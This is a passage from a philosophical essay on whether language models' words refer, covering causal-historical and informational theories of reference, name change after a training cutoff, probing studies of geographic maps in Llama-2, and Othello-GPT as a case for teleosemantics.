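Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, raise a different objection. They agree that it matters in practice whether "Peano" in a model's biography of Peano refers to anyone. If it doesn't, we can't say that the biography gets his life right or wrong, except relative to some reader's interpretation. They also grant that causal histories may account for how a narrow class of expressions refers, chiefly names and words for natural kinds. But it is hard to say what object "democracy" or "love" would be traced back to, and "here" and "us" depend on a speaker with a location and companions.

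The Peano case doesn't depend on extending the theory to those words. The deeper disagreement is over names themselves. Baggio and Murphy are internalists, who hold that a word serves as an instruction to the mind of whoever hears or uses it. In their view, people communicate because their minds respond to words similarly enough, without any link between the words and outside objects. They follow Peter Strawson in saying that people, not words, refer. They argue that Luke's text message and the ants' trail present a reader with exactly the same data, so the difference lies in the reader's mind, where Luke's message prompts the thought that somebody meant something.

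A forged banknote can also look the same to a shopkeeper as a real one, though only the real one came from the central bank. Two things can look alike to us and still differ in ways that aren't just in our heads. Baggio and Murphy ask what would follow if a model trained only on photographs of ant trails that accidentally spelled English sentences became as fluent as a model trained on Wikipedia. They think it obvious that nothing of philosophical interest would. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree that the ant-trained model's "Peano" refers to nobody. But the two models are equally fluent by stipulation, so the history of their training data distinguishes them, which is the externalist's point.

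Baggio and Murphy also suspect that people can't connect words to the world any more than machines can. If so, their argument gives no reason to treat a model's "Peano" differently from Luke's. They end with a compromise: a model's text about electrons can be about electrons, and so can be judged true or false, even though the model doesn't refer to anything. The model's sentences would then have about the same standing as the lines in a railway timetable, which can be true or false although the timetable itself doesn't refer to anything.

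### Libraries, photocopiers and Marion Starlight

Lederman and Mahowald develop such a view in detail in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* The psychologist Alison Gopnik has described language models as a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written without having thoughts of its own. Lederman and Mahowald call this view bibliotechnism. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet in a basic way, because the biographer has beliefs and intentions. The same word in the thousandth printed copy refers derivatively. If a page from that copy blew into a malfunctioning photocopier, the accidental copies would refer to Shakespeare too. On this account, derivative reference requires a causal connection to an original, but the copying machine doesn't need intentions, so the objection about missing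 intentions doesn't arise.

The obvious difficulty is that models write sentences nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald approach this through two simpler programs. One draws single words at random from a body of text. Each word is a copy and refers as the original did, but any sentence the words form is accidental and means nothing as a whole. The other program takes an existing sentence about Shakespeare's birth and swaps in a different name, giving "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original. Modern models preserve something richer, which Lederman and Mahowald call intelligibility. They produce intelligible text when trained on it, and would presumably produce gibberish if trained on gibberish.

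Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models are sensitive only to statistical patterns. They imagine a community whose language looks exactly like English but means something wildly different. A model trained on that community's texts could end up with the same weights as ours. That is true, but a photocopier responds only to ink, and it still preserves the words on the page. It also isn't strange for two identical systems to refer to different things, since speakers on Earth and Twin Earth do.

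Lederman and Mahowald consider names that a model makes up a more serious problem. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet on behalf of the third estate, played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. They take this to be Robespierre. Presumably nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training data. In a harder version, a model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which nobody could have referred to before.

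If bibliotechnism is correct, human intentions must enter somewhere else. Lederman and Mahowald consider four places:

- The people who rate answers in post-training might supply them, but models without that training could probably manage the task as well.
- The developers might have intended the model's words to be meaningful. In that case, if one team built a model as a chatbot and another built the same model to measure the probability of sentences, only the chatbot's words would refer, which seems odd.
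- The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever the story describes, but the same prompt could come from a random generator, and the story would seem no less meaningful.
- The reader's understanding might be enough, which they find the most promising option, although a reader can understand a sentence that the wind has written in sand equally well.

They also consider whether the model itself intends "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationism, which they associate with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, holds that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives this view some credence should count invented names as evidence that models have intentions, so the model may have the intention it seemed to lack.

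A simpler explanation is available for Marion Starlight. Kripke allowed people to introduce a name by description, and Koch thinks a model could in principle do this too. The words "French Revolution" and "Committee of Public Safety" have inherited reference, so a description built from them might pass some on to the new name. However, the description doesn't fit anyone exactly. The famous pamphlet about the third estate was by the abbé Sieyès, who outlived the Revolution by decades. If the name still refers to Robespierre, as it seems to, something other than an exact fit connects it to him, most likely whatever state inside the model led it to choose those facts. This case therefore gives the model's internal states a larger role than the comparison with a library allows.

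### What freezing leaves alone

Suppose a model's "Peano" does refer to Peano, either because training joined it to the chain or because its words are derivative in the way copies are. Freezing the weights doesn't change that. The naming and the links that led to the training text are in the past, and later events can't break them. Koch requires only that the user of a name form no conflicting intention after learning it, and a model with frozen weights is very unlikely to form one.

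Suppose archivists discover, a year after the model's training cutoff, that one of Peano's students wrote a paper everyone had credited to Peano. The model will go on crediting Peano, and it will be wrong about him, just as Luke is. The name still refers to Peano, whether the speaker's belief was false when the speaker acquired it or became false later.

### When the name moves after the cutoff

In the cases so far, the world or our knowledge of it has changed, but what a name refers to can also change. In 1973, Gareth Evans used the history of "Madagascar" to argue that Kripke's theory was incomplete. The word originally named a part of the African mainland. According to Sattig's summary in *Proper Name Change* (1998), Marco Polo applied it to the island off the coast, mistakenly believing that he was following native usage. He therefore had the intention that Kripke's theory requires, and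 everyone since has intended to use the name as their predecessors did. The theory thus seems to imply that "Madagascar" still refers to part of the mainland, when it clearly refers to the island.

Evans proposed that a name refers to the main causal source of the information its users associate with it. At first, the information people associated with "Madagascar" came mostly from the mainland. Once sailors and mapmakers were using the name in reports of the island, the island became the main source and therefore the referent. Evans took the information to consist of beliefs. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued in 2021 that philosophers should remove such human details from theories of reference before applying them to AI, and Koch does so here. He suggests that a model's information could be what training has stored about the words that surround the name, and that the name refers to the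 main source of the information held by the people who wrote the training texts.

In this imaginary example, there are two islets. The northern one has a lighthouse, and people have called it Skerra for centuries. The southern one has no lighthouse. Every page about Skerra in a model's training data is about the northern islet. Soon after the training cutoff, a successful film shot on the southern islet calls it Skerra by mistake. Visitors, the ferry company and the map publishers adopt the name, believing it is the local one, and within two years even the islanders have given in. A visitor now asks the model, which has no search tool, whether Skerra has a lighthouse, and the model says yes.

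If the model's "Skerra" still refers to the northern islet, the model's answer is true, though the visitor will misunderstand it. This assumes that a name's reference depends on how its user acquired it. Koch's version of Kripke's theory supports this, because training joined the model to a chain that leads to the northern islet. Evans's account supports it too, because nearly everything the model has stored under "Skerra" came from that islet. Kripke's unamended theory implies that other speakers, including the visitors, also still refer to the northern islet, whereas Evans's account implies that they now refer to the southern one and so use the same word as the model for a different place.

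*Madagascar revisited* (2014) draws a distinction that helps to explain why the visitors' name might come to refer to a different islet when the model's doesn't. The paper contrasts "Madagascar" with Kripke's "Gödel" example in terms of de re and de dicto intentions. A de dicto intention is to use a name for whatever other people use it for. A de re intention is to use it for a particular thing, such as the island in front of the ship. The visitors have both intentions, but the islet they are standing on is not the one that the name used to stand for, so the two intentions are about different islets. The model has never encountered the southern islet under that name, so nothing shifts its use of the name to that islet.

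Alternatively, what the name refers to when the model uses it might change with the community's use, in which case the model's answer is false. Reference would then have to depend partly on what other speakers do when the model produces the word, not only on what they did before its training. Putnam's example of elms and beeches suggests how this could work. Someone who can't tell the trees apart still uses "beech" for beeches because they defer to experts, and an earlier version of Mandelkern and Linzen's paper specifies contemporaneous experts. But it isn't clear what would make a model defer to people who first spoke after its training ended. A guidebook printed before the film and still on sale is surely about the northern islet. Unlike the guidebook, the model writes new sentences, but it draws on text from the same period.

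Michaelson's *The Vagaries of Reference* supports the same verdict in a different way. It defends the causal theory against the "Madagascar" case by treating the utterance of a name as an event, some of whose features become clear only later. Koch takes this to mean that what a name refers to at one time can depend partly on what happens afterward. On this view, freezing a model's weights wouldn't fix what its words refer to. But the model still wouldn't be tracking any change, because its states would be exactly the same before and after it.

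The name might also be ambiguous. Santambrogio (2014) argues in *Did Madagascar undergo a change in referent?* that the old name never changed its referent and that a new name came into being. If the same is true of "Skerra", there are now two names with one spelling, and the model learned only the older one, which it uses when it mentions Skerra unprompted. The visitor's question, however, contains the newer name, and Koch allows that a chatbot can pick up a name from a user's message and inherit its reference for the length of that chat. The name "Skerra" in the answer may then come from the visitor, while the information about the lighthouse comes from the training data. Someone who gives both sources equal weight will conclude that nothing determines which islet the answer is about. Mandelkern and Linzen's earlier version concedes that models probably belong to many speech communities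 and that this could make their reference indeterminate, but adds that the same is plausibly true of people on a smaller scale.

Suppose an islander who moved abroad before the film gives a tourist the same answer. Most of us would say that she told the truth about the northern islet and misunderstood the question. The model's answer also seems best read as being about the northern islet, as long as the conversation contains only the bare name. If the visitor had first described the long beach where the film crew worked, and the model had replied that this islet has a lighthouse, its answer would be about the southern islet and false. In the original exchange, the model is out of date about how people use the word "Skerra", but it isn't mistaken about either islet, and neither has changed since its cutoff.

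## The map of places inside a text-only model

The causal-historical theory traces a name back through the people who used it and mostly leaves out the speaker's internal states. Informational theories explain reference by what those states depend on. For place names, researchers can partly measure this dependence in a model by comparing its activations for a name with the place's position on the globe.

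### Reading latitude from activations

In 2023, people were arguing over whether language models learn anything beyond a huge stock of superficial statistics. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, took the question as literally as they could and tried to extract a map of the world. They used Llama-2 in three sizes, from 7 to 70 billion weights, and Pythia, a family of smaller open models. They compiled six sets of names:

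- 39,585 places around the world
- 29,997 places in the United States
- 19,838 places in New York City
- 37,539 historical figures, with their years of death
- 31,321 songs, films and books, with their release dates
- 28,389 New York Times headlines, with their dates of publication

They fitted linear probes to the activations at each name's last token and tested them on names left out of the fitting. They scored the predictions with R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A probe that always guesses the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. On the largest Llama-2, the probes scored 0.91 for world places, 0.86 for American places, 0.84 for years of death and 0.89 for release dates, but only 0.36 for New York City, where most of the entries are obscure. Scores rose through the first half of the model's layers and then levelled off. Non-linear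 probes, which are more flexible, scored hardly any higher, so the information must be present in a fairly simple form.

Gurnee and Tegmark noted that the geometry in this result could come from the probe rather than the model. The model might store only which country each place is in, as a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. The probe could then learn that the feature for France goes with about 47 degrees north, and put every French place in the middle of France. To test this, they refitted the probes with one country left out at a time. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own predicted position was. The error would be 0.5 by chance. For the largest model, it rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at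 the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this only weak evidence that the model itself has a layout. A hierarchy of regions that ignores national borders could produce the same result.

To find out whether the model uses the information a probe reads, Gurnee and Tegmark looked for single neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. They set one "time neuron" in the smallest Llama-2 to different values while the model completed a sentence saying that a certain song, film or book was written in "19…", and the predicted decade changed with the value. They did less with places, only setting two "space neurons" to zero, one at a time, and looking for the contexts in which the model's predictions worsened most. With one of them set to zero, the model got worse at predicting the word "Europe" in a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes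 in Europe.

Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, re-examined the American places and the release dates and found that their layouts curve through several dimensions, in a way that separates the decades, and many of the states, from one another. Modell then pushed the activations for 1,400 works towards chosen points on the time curve. This made the smallest Llama-2 more likely to give a release year near the target. The effect was strongest at layers 8 to 14 of 32, and there was none from layer 20 on. Neither study moved a city's activations eastward and checked whether the model's answers about the city's time zone changed, so the evidence that a model uses its layout is better for dates than for places.

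### How much of the map is in the words

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, propose an explanation for the layout. They assume that how often two place names occur together, adjusted for how common each name is, depends only on the distance between the places. For simple word-vector models and evenly spaced places, they prove that the learned vectors then vary in smooth waves across the map. The broadest waves are the strongest, and a linear probe can recover coordinates from fairly few of them. The American states aren't evenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues computed the expected pattern for the states numerically. It agreed well with word vectors and with the activations of a large language model.

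If word counts can produce a map, a probe may work without a language model. Barenholtz tested this in *World Properties without World Models* (2026), using Gurnee and Tegmark's data. The fixed vectors of older systems such as GloVe summarise which words a word tends to appear near. Barenholtz averaged these vectors over the words in each name and trained the same kind of probe on the averages. The probe scored between 0.50 and 0.59 on coordinates, depending on the system. This worked partly because the names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while the names of western places have vectors closer to those of American universities such as "ucla" and "purdue".

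Averaged word vectors can't distinguish two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also tried Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate fixed vector for each Wikipedia article. These are the results for the 5,984 test places that have such a vector:

| What the probe reads | R² for latitude / longitude | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, vector for the article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km |
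| Pythia, 2.8 billion weights | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2, 7 billion weights | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km |

Barenholtz says that the article vectors match Pythia. That is true of R², but Pythia's typical error is only half as large.

More damagingly, Barenholtz found that always guessing the average position for a place's country would score 0.96 or 0.97, which is better than Llama-2. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated only weakly with the true positions, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Barenholtz infers that most of Llama-2's advantage over word vectors comes from getting the country right.

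This seems to understate what is in the activations. When nearly all the variation lies between countries, a probe trained on the whole world gains almost nothing by learning how towns are arranged within one of them. Barenholtz also removed from the activations everything that a place's country could predict, then trained a new probe on what was left. The correlations within countries rose to 0.55 and 0.53. They were still 0.46 and 0.39 after Barenholtz also removed what the fixed word vectors could predict. So even the smallest Llama-2 has some layout within countries that can't be predicted linearly from the country or the word vectors. Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding can't show that language models have a model of the world, not that they lack one. A better test would use places whose names and neighbours suggest the wrong position, such as towns in Louisiana with French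 names.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, distinguish the world from the data people derive from it. They count a network's model of the world as learned only if no equally simple function could extract that model directly from the data. They doubt that the maps Gurnee and Tegmark found meet this condition, because word counts already contain rough geographic information.

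This is a good reason not to credit the network with working out geography for itself, but a much weaker reason to deny that its states are about places. If ordinary text contains a rough map of the world, then what people write must depend on where places are, and an informational theory requires that kind of dependence.

### Why a matching layout is not enough

If the activations represented geography just because their layout matches it, whatever caused the match, then geography would also represent the activations. Resemblance is symmetric and representation usually isn't, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. France resembles a map of France as much as the map resembles France, but France doesn't represent the map.

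The probe has to rotate, stretch and shift the model's layout to fit our coordinates, and with enough freedom it could fit almost any set of points to almost any other. Li and colleagues therefore insist on choosing a class of simple functions in advance. Even a match found with simple functions doesn't guarantee that the places exist. Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Max Louwerse and Nick Benesh, which found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of the fictional Middle-earth.

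Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the example of two rooms that are both at 72°F, with a thermometer in one of them that reads 72. The reading matches both rooms, but it carries information only about the room the thermometer is in, because only a change in that room's temperature would have changed it. Similarly, the layout of places inside Llama-2 would match a duplicate Earth across the galaxy as well as it matches ours. But it depends only on ours, because if our cities had been elsewhere, people would have written different things about them.

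### Dretske's definition of information

Dretske defines this dependence in terms of probability. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

P(*s* is *F* | *r* and *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1.

Here *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A petrol gauge carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if, given its reading, the tank is certain to contain some.

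Dretske requires a probability of 1. He imagines drawing a ball from a bag that contains 94 red balls and 6 white ones. Someone who knows only what the bag contains doesn't know that the ball is red, and Dretske sees no reason to say that they have that information either. His xerox principle also requires information to survive copying. If C carries the information that B, and B carries the information that A, then C should carry the information that A. If a probability of 0.91 were enough at each of two steps, the probability across both could fall to about 0.83 (0.91 × 0.91), and the information would be lost even though each step had passed it on.

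There are many more than two steps between a city and a model's activations, and few of them are perfect. Suppose a probe places 100 names in France, and 94 of those places are there. The activations might raise the probability that one of these places is in France from 0.05 to 0.94, but on Dretske's definition they don't carry the information that it is in France. They could still carry the weaker information that it is in Europe, if no place outside Europe could produce activations like these. In Barenholtz's measurements, half of the predictions from the smallest Llama-2 were within 758 km of the true position, so the probability that a place is within that distance of its predicted position is about one half. The activations may contain more information than a linear probe extracts, but it would be surprising if any method raised the probability to 1.

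Dretske relaxes the requirement by treating some conditions as fixed. When engineers say that an instrument carries information about pressure, they ignore the possibility that its spring might suddenly lose its stiffness. Perhaps we can also ignore the possibility that everyone who has written about Paris is wrong about where it is. That is reasonable for Paris, since thousands of independent texts agree, but much less so for a hamlet that appears on three websites, one of which puts it in the wrong valley. Someone could instead require only a raised probability rather than certainty, but they would have to give up the xerox principle, which a theory about text badly needs.

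Information in Dretske's sense can't be false, whatever the threshold. A theory of content therefore has to explain how a state that gets its content from information can still be wrong.

### Horses, and cows at dusk

That raises the disjunction problem again. Suppose a woman has an internal state that occurs when she sees a horse and occasionally when she sees a cow at dusk. If the state means *horse or cow at dusk*, she isn't mistaking the cow for a horse. A causal theory has to explain why this reading is wrong without assuming what the state means.

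One remedy is to count only the causes that operate in good conditions, such as daylight and close range. Jerry Fodor objected in 1984 that this doesn't explain why the state should still mean *horse* when conditions are bad. It could just as well mean *horse* by day and *horse or cow* at dusk.

Language models face the same difficulty with short or ambiguous texts. "We drove up to Paris on Saturday" might be about Paris, Texas. Without other clues in the context, the model will presumably compute much the same activations as for the French capital. Either those activations represent the French city and are wrong in this case, or they represent *the French Paris, or the Texan one in vague messages* and are right.

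### A learning period with a definite end

Dretske answers that a state gets its content while the creature is learning. He compares it to blue ink on a map, which means water because mapmakers use it to carry information about water, even where a mapmaker has coloured a dry field blue by mistake. Learning can give neurons such a role without anyone assigning it. An adult shows a child birds and other things, and corrects the child's answers until a state in the child's head responds reliably to birds. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same state occurs. Because that state developed to carry the information that something is a bird, it misrepresents the plane as a bird.

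The Stanford Encyclopedia summarises three objections Fodor made to this. First, there is no principled way to say when learning has stopped, since children go on using words both rightly and wrongly for years. Second, suppose the woman had learned *horse* this way and met her first cow at dusk the day after her training ended. The cow would have set off the same state a day earlier, so we could equally say that she learned *horse or cow at dusk*. Third, if we answer that her teacher meant her to learn *horse*, we are explaining the meaning of her state by the meaning of her teacher's.

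A training run ends with its last update, and every later activation falls outside the learning period. The line is therefore sharp, which answers that part of the first objection, but it is less clear whether the line is principled. Developers may stop because the budget has run out or a release date is near, and it would be odd if the content of a state depended on that. They can also keep training a copy of the model, in which case learning would end for one set of weights at a moment when it was still under way for the other.

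The second objection still holds, and for a model we can check it. A developer can save the weights from just before the last update and run the model with them on the vague sentence about Paris. That update will hardly have changed the result, so any confusion the released model shows was almost certainly there during training too. If confusions during training count towards content, the state's content includes Paris, Texas.

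The third objection takes a different form here. No teacher intends a state to mean Paris during pretraining, so the explanation doesn't presuppose a teacher's intentions, but something else has to favour *Paris, France* over the disjunction. The obvious candidate is correction during training. Texts about the two cities continue differently, so a model that confuses them makes worse predictions, and training adjusts the weights to separate them. This works only to the extent that the training text distinguishes the cities. It also moves the theory some way towards teleosemantics, because it relies on what training selected a state to do as well as on what the state carried information about.

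*Covariance II* (Cummins 1989) and the chapter after it add two more difficulties. The first is that the learning account covers only learned states, while many cognitive scientists think much of the mind is innate. This doesn't affect language models, whose weights begin as random numbers. Cummins also doubts that learners ever reach the perfect reliability that Dretske's definition requires. If learning requires reaching it, there may be no cases of learning. This second difficulty applies fully to language models, because every one so far has still made errors at the end of training.

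### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own theory leaves out the history of a state and considers only what its causes now depend on. On this theory, a state means *horse* if it meets three conditions:

1. It is a law that horses cause the state.
2. If anything else causes the state, it does so only because horses do, and horses would still cause the state if the other thing didn't.
3. This dependence holds at the time in question, and isn't just a matter of how the state came about.

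Cows at dusk cause the state only because horses do and the cows look like horses. If horses didn't cause it, cows wouldn't either. But if the woman learned to recognise cows in poor light, horses would still cause the state. So the state means *horse*. The third condition deals with cases like Pavlov's dogs, which came to salivate at a bell only because they already salivated at food. Without this condition, the theory might imply that salivation means *food*, which it doesn't.

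Cummins objects that the asymmetry depends on breaking the two connections in different ways. Horses and cows at dusk both cause the state by looking like horses. To make cows depend on horses, we have to imagine that this look stops causing the state, which cuts off both animals. If a disease changed how horses look instead, cows at dusk would still cause the state. To make horses independent of cows, we have to imagine that cows stop looking like horses, because if the look stopped causing the state, horses would be cut off too. Cummins admits that this doesn't decisively refute the theory, but thinks that a theory which needs such careful handling no longer explains much. *Naturalizing Semantics* (1990), a dissertation on Dretske's and Fodor's theories, concludes that neither adequately accounts for error.

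By Fodor's conditions, the state that Llama-2 computes for Paris means *text about Paris*, because the city's connection to the state depends on the text's connection but not the other way round. The word "Paris" in a prompt causes the state, while the city causes it, if at all, only through what people write. If text about Paris stopped causing the state, the city would therefore stop causing it too. But if the city stopped giving rise to any text, perhaps because everyone had moved away and lost interest in it, the word "Paris" in a prompt would still cause the state.

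The word has this effect only because people once wrote about the city and developers trained a model on what they wrote, but the third condition excludes facts about how the connection arose.

### Retinal images and text

Fodor discussed the same problem for perception in 1990. If dogs affected a person's brain through just one pattern of light on the retina, the state it caused would mean *doggish retinal pattern*, by the reasoning just applied to Paris. In fact, many patterns, sounds and smells can cause the state, and if any one of them stopped doing so, the others would maintain its connection with dogs. But then there is no single connection on which all the others depend, so the theory implies that the state has no content. The same is true of a model, because "Paris", "the French capital" and the Czech "Paříž" can all lead to information about the city. So this result counts against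 language models only if it also counts against people who see dogs.

One possible solution for perception is to appeal to function. Rabbits need to avoid dogs and have no use for facts about their own retinas, so perhaps the function of certain neurons in a rabbit is to register dogs. This helps less with pretraining, where a model succeeds by matching text. Rewarding a model for true answers could make a difference, but whether it does again depends on a theory of selection.

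Dretske offered another reply in 1986, which Cummins discusses. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that align them with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards to the north, so it leads them away from the surface, where the oxygen would kill them. If someone moves a southern bacterium to the North Atlantic, it swims up and dies. We could say that its magnets misrepresented the direction of oxygen-free water, or that they represented the magnetic field correctly and the bacterium was unlucky. Dretske thought that nothing settles which description is right for so simple a creature. But if a creature also had a temperature sensor, and either signal could produce the same internal state, that state would reliably indicate oxygen-free water but not the magnetic field or the temperature. If the creature could also learn new cues, there would be no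 fixed list of signals for the state to be about.

A model's state for Paris is like the state with two sensors, because no single piece of text is necessary to produce it. A frozen model can't add new cues to its weights, but if a user writes "let's call Paris Zed" and then asks about Zed, the model can presumably use what it has stored about Paris, so the list of texts that can produce the state stays open. Cummins thinks Dretske's reply works only by asking what a state would indicate in ideal conditions, and that it leaves the disjunction problem unsolved. This seems right, because the reply gives us a reason to prefer *Paris* to any particular string of letters as the state's content, but it doesn't help rule out Paris, Texas.

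Karkada and colleagues provide some experimental support for looking beyond particular pieces of text for an explanation. Word vectors for the months form a circle in calendar order. When the researchers deleted all the counts of how often two months occur together, the circle remained because many other words depend on the season. For example, "ski" occurs more often with "December" than with "August". The researchers expect a similar argument to apply to geography. The layout doesn't depend on any particular set of sentences, and the best explanation for why so many different words support it is that something outside the text, such as the time of year, affected them all. But the mathematics doesn't require the common factor to be real. For Middle-earth, it was presumably the geography that Tolkien invented.

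*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments in which a model receives evidence about, for example, a horse in one form and then has to predict the word "horse" in another. Attention in the middle layers carries the evidence to the position where the model predicts the word. This leaves open what connects either the evidence or the word with horses, so it is not referential grounding.

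Unlike a retinal image, text is written to tell someone something, and people wrote the text about Paris because they had Paris in mind. An informational theorist can use this fact without arguing in a circle if the theory separately explains what the writers' thoughts were about. The model's states would then get their content partly from other people's thoughts, which some philosophers will regard as too much like the way a printed timetable gets its meaning.

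The reading *text about Paris* also has a problem that the disjunctive reading had. If every guidebook put a hamlet on the wrong bank of a river, a model trained on those guidebooks might do the same. If the model's state were about the text, it would be accurate, because it would match the text. But Luke, the student who read that Peano proved incompleteness, depended on text just as much, and nobody would say that his belief is about the article and is true. Anyone who wants to treat the model differently needs to find a relevant difference other than dependence on text.

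## A game board inside a network, and a chatbot trained on ratings

The relevant difference between Luke and a language model might lie in what the model's states did that led training to favour them. Teleosemantics relies on such facts. Most versions rest on the selected-effects theory of function, under which useless side effects, such as the thumping of a heart, are not functions.

A frog's eye contains cells that fire when a fly crosses its field of view, and the frog's tongue then shoots out. Frogs whose cells responded to flies ate better and left more offspring, so the cells' function is to indicate prey. When they fire at a passing pellet, they misrepresent it, and they would still do so if pellets outnumbered flies. Landau and Keren point out that a state's function also depends on the parts of the system that use it, which in the frog are the parts that control the tongue. To apply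 the theory to a network, researchers therefore need to know why training kept a state and what the rest of the network does with it. They have come closest to knowing both for a small network that predicts moves in a board game.

### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Two people play Othello by placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, they flip the trapped discs to their own colour. Every move must trap at least one disc, so the legal moves depend on the current colours of the discs, which keep changing. A written list of moves, such as "F5, D6, C3", doesn't show the colours.

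In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network called Othello-GPT on lists of moves from Othello games. It had 8 layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. Nobody gave it the rules or any sign that the tokens stood for squares on a grid. The researchers trained one version on about 140,000 games between people and another on 20 million games that a program generated by choosing legal moves at random.

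The researchers gave each version the beginning of an unfamiliar game and checked whether its top prediction was a legal move. The version trained on random games predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time and the version trained on human games 5.17%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a version without any games that began with it. Its error rate was still only 0.02%.

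Li and colleagues then trained probes to read the colour of each square off the activations. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20%. Slightly more complex probes got only 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer, compared with 26.2% for the same layer of an untrained network. To find out whether the network used this information, they altered the activations until the probe gave a different colour for one square. They then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board, counting both wrongly included and wrongly omitted moves. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 if the intervention had done nothing. The intervention worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce. Those boards can't have appeared in training, so the network can't have been recalling what usually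 followed them.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) later corrected part of this picture by showing that linear probes work very well if they are trained on the right distinction. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, and its activations record whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. Nanda and colleagues could also flip a disc in the network's internal board by adding a vector to the activations, which left an average of 0.10 errors. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports a similar linear code, even in a version of the network with a single layer.

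In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's states may have contents that don't match human concepts. Othello-GPT is a mild example. A person describing the board would name the colours, and researchers who at first looked only for colours missed how simply the network encoded the board.

Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of a game, the network often computes the legal moves in a layer before the one where the complete board appears. They suggest that simpler rules may be enough once few squares are empty. Altering the network's internal board late in the game still changed the predicted moves as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors. The board state therefore affects the predicted moves, but it doesn't fully explain how the network finds them.

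The finding doesn't depend on one design. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello. When trained on all the random games, the models made illegal next moves less than 0.1% of the time. The error rate rose to 2.8–6.2% when they had to produce two moves in a row, and was 21.9–37.2% on human games. Yuan and Søgaard also found that a simple transformation could align one model's activations with another's. They take this as evidence against the view that a system trained only on text cannot solve the symbol grounding problem, but the alignment only connects one network's vectors to another's.

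Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained similar networks on pairs of games with conflicting rules. In one variant, a move turns over only the discs at the two ends of a trapped line, so the same list of moves can lead to a different board than under the ordinary rules. The networks encoded the board in largely the same way for both games. A probe trained on one game could be used to alter the encoded board in the other almost as effectively as a probe trained on that other game. When an opening is legal in both games, the moves don't determine which board is right, and training rewards a network for hedging between them. This raises the disjunction problem again, because the state for a square could stand for its owner under the ordinary rules or under the variant.

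### What the board states are for

Coelho Mollo and Millière use Othello-GPT to argue that prediction alone can give an internal state a function that involves something beyond the text. Training rewarded the network only for predicting moves, which they call its proximate function. States that carried information about the board improved the predictions, so training strengthened them, and they acquired the further function of carrying that information. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), also hold that language model training is selective in the way teleosemantics requires, using Othello-GPT as a case study.

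On this account, the interventions produce misrepresentation. If a researcher changes the state for square D3 from "yours" to "mine", that state does not match the position the moves led to. The rest of the network uses the state as usual and predicts moves that fit the altered board.

The weights stay frozen during these tests, so Othello-GPT can't learn a new rule. It can still follow a game for as long as someone supplies the moves, because each new move in the context changes its board states as the rules require.

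The example is less helpful on whether a state is about the world or about text. Given the rules, a list of moves determines the board, so a state that is accurate about one is accurate about the other. The random games had no physical board. Suppose a scribe at a tournament writes D3 when the player chose D6, and both moves were legal. The network will compute the position that would have followed D3. We could say the network is wrong about the discs on the table or right about the game in the transcript. Its training rewarded matching transcripts, which gives us no reason to prefer the first description. Most facts don't follow from text in this way, because no set of rules guarantees that a bridge is open when a newspaper reports that it is.

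Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that games are special because they have fixed pieces and strict rules. But they argue that in ordinary language, there are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations, so a network that tracks the situation can predict many descriptions with less machinery than one that stores each description separately. They expect this to give a network's internal states world-involving functions only in limited domains, and they make this claim "more tentatively" than their claim about models trained on ratings.

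### Ratings as a source of norms

In the 2026 paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière require a state to have both a causal-informational link to something in the world and a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information. They think the second condition is harder for a language model to meet, because pretraining adjusts a model only to improve its next-token predictions.

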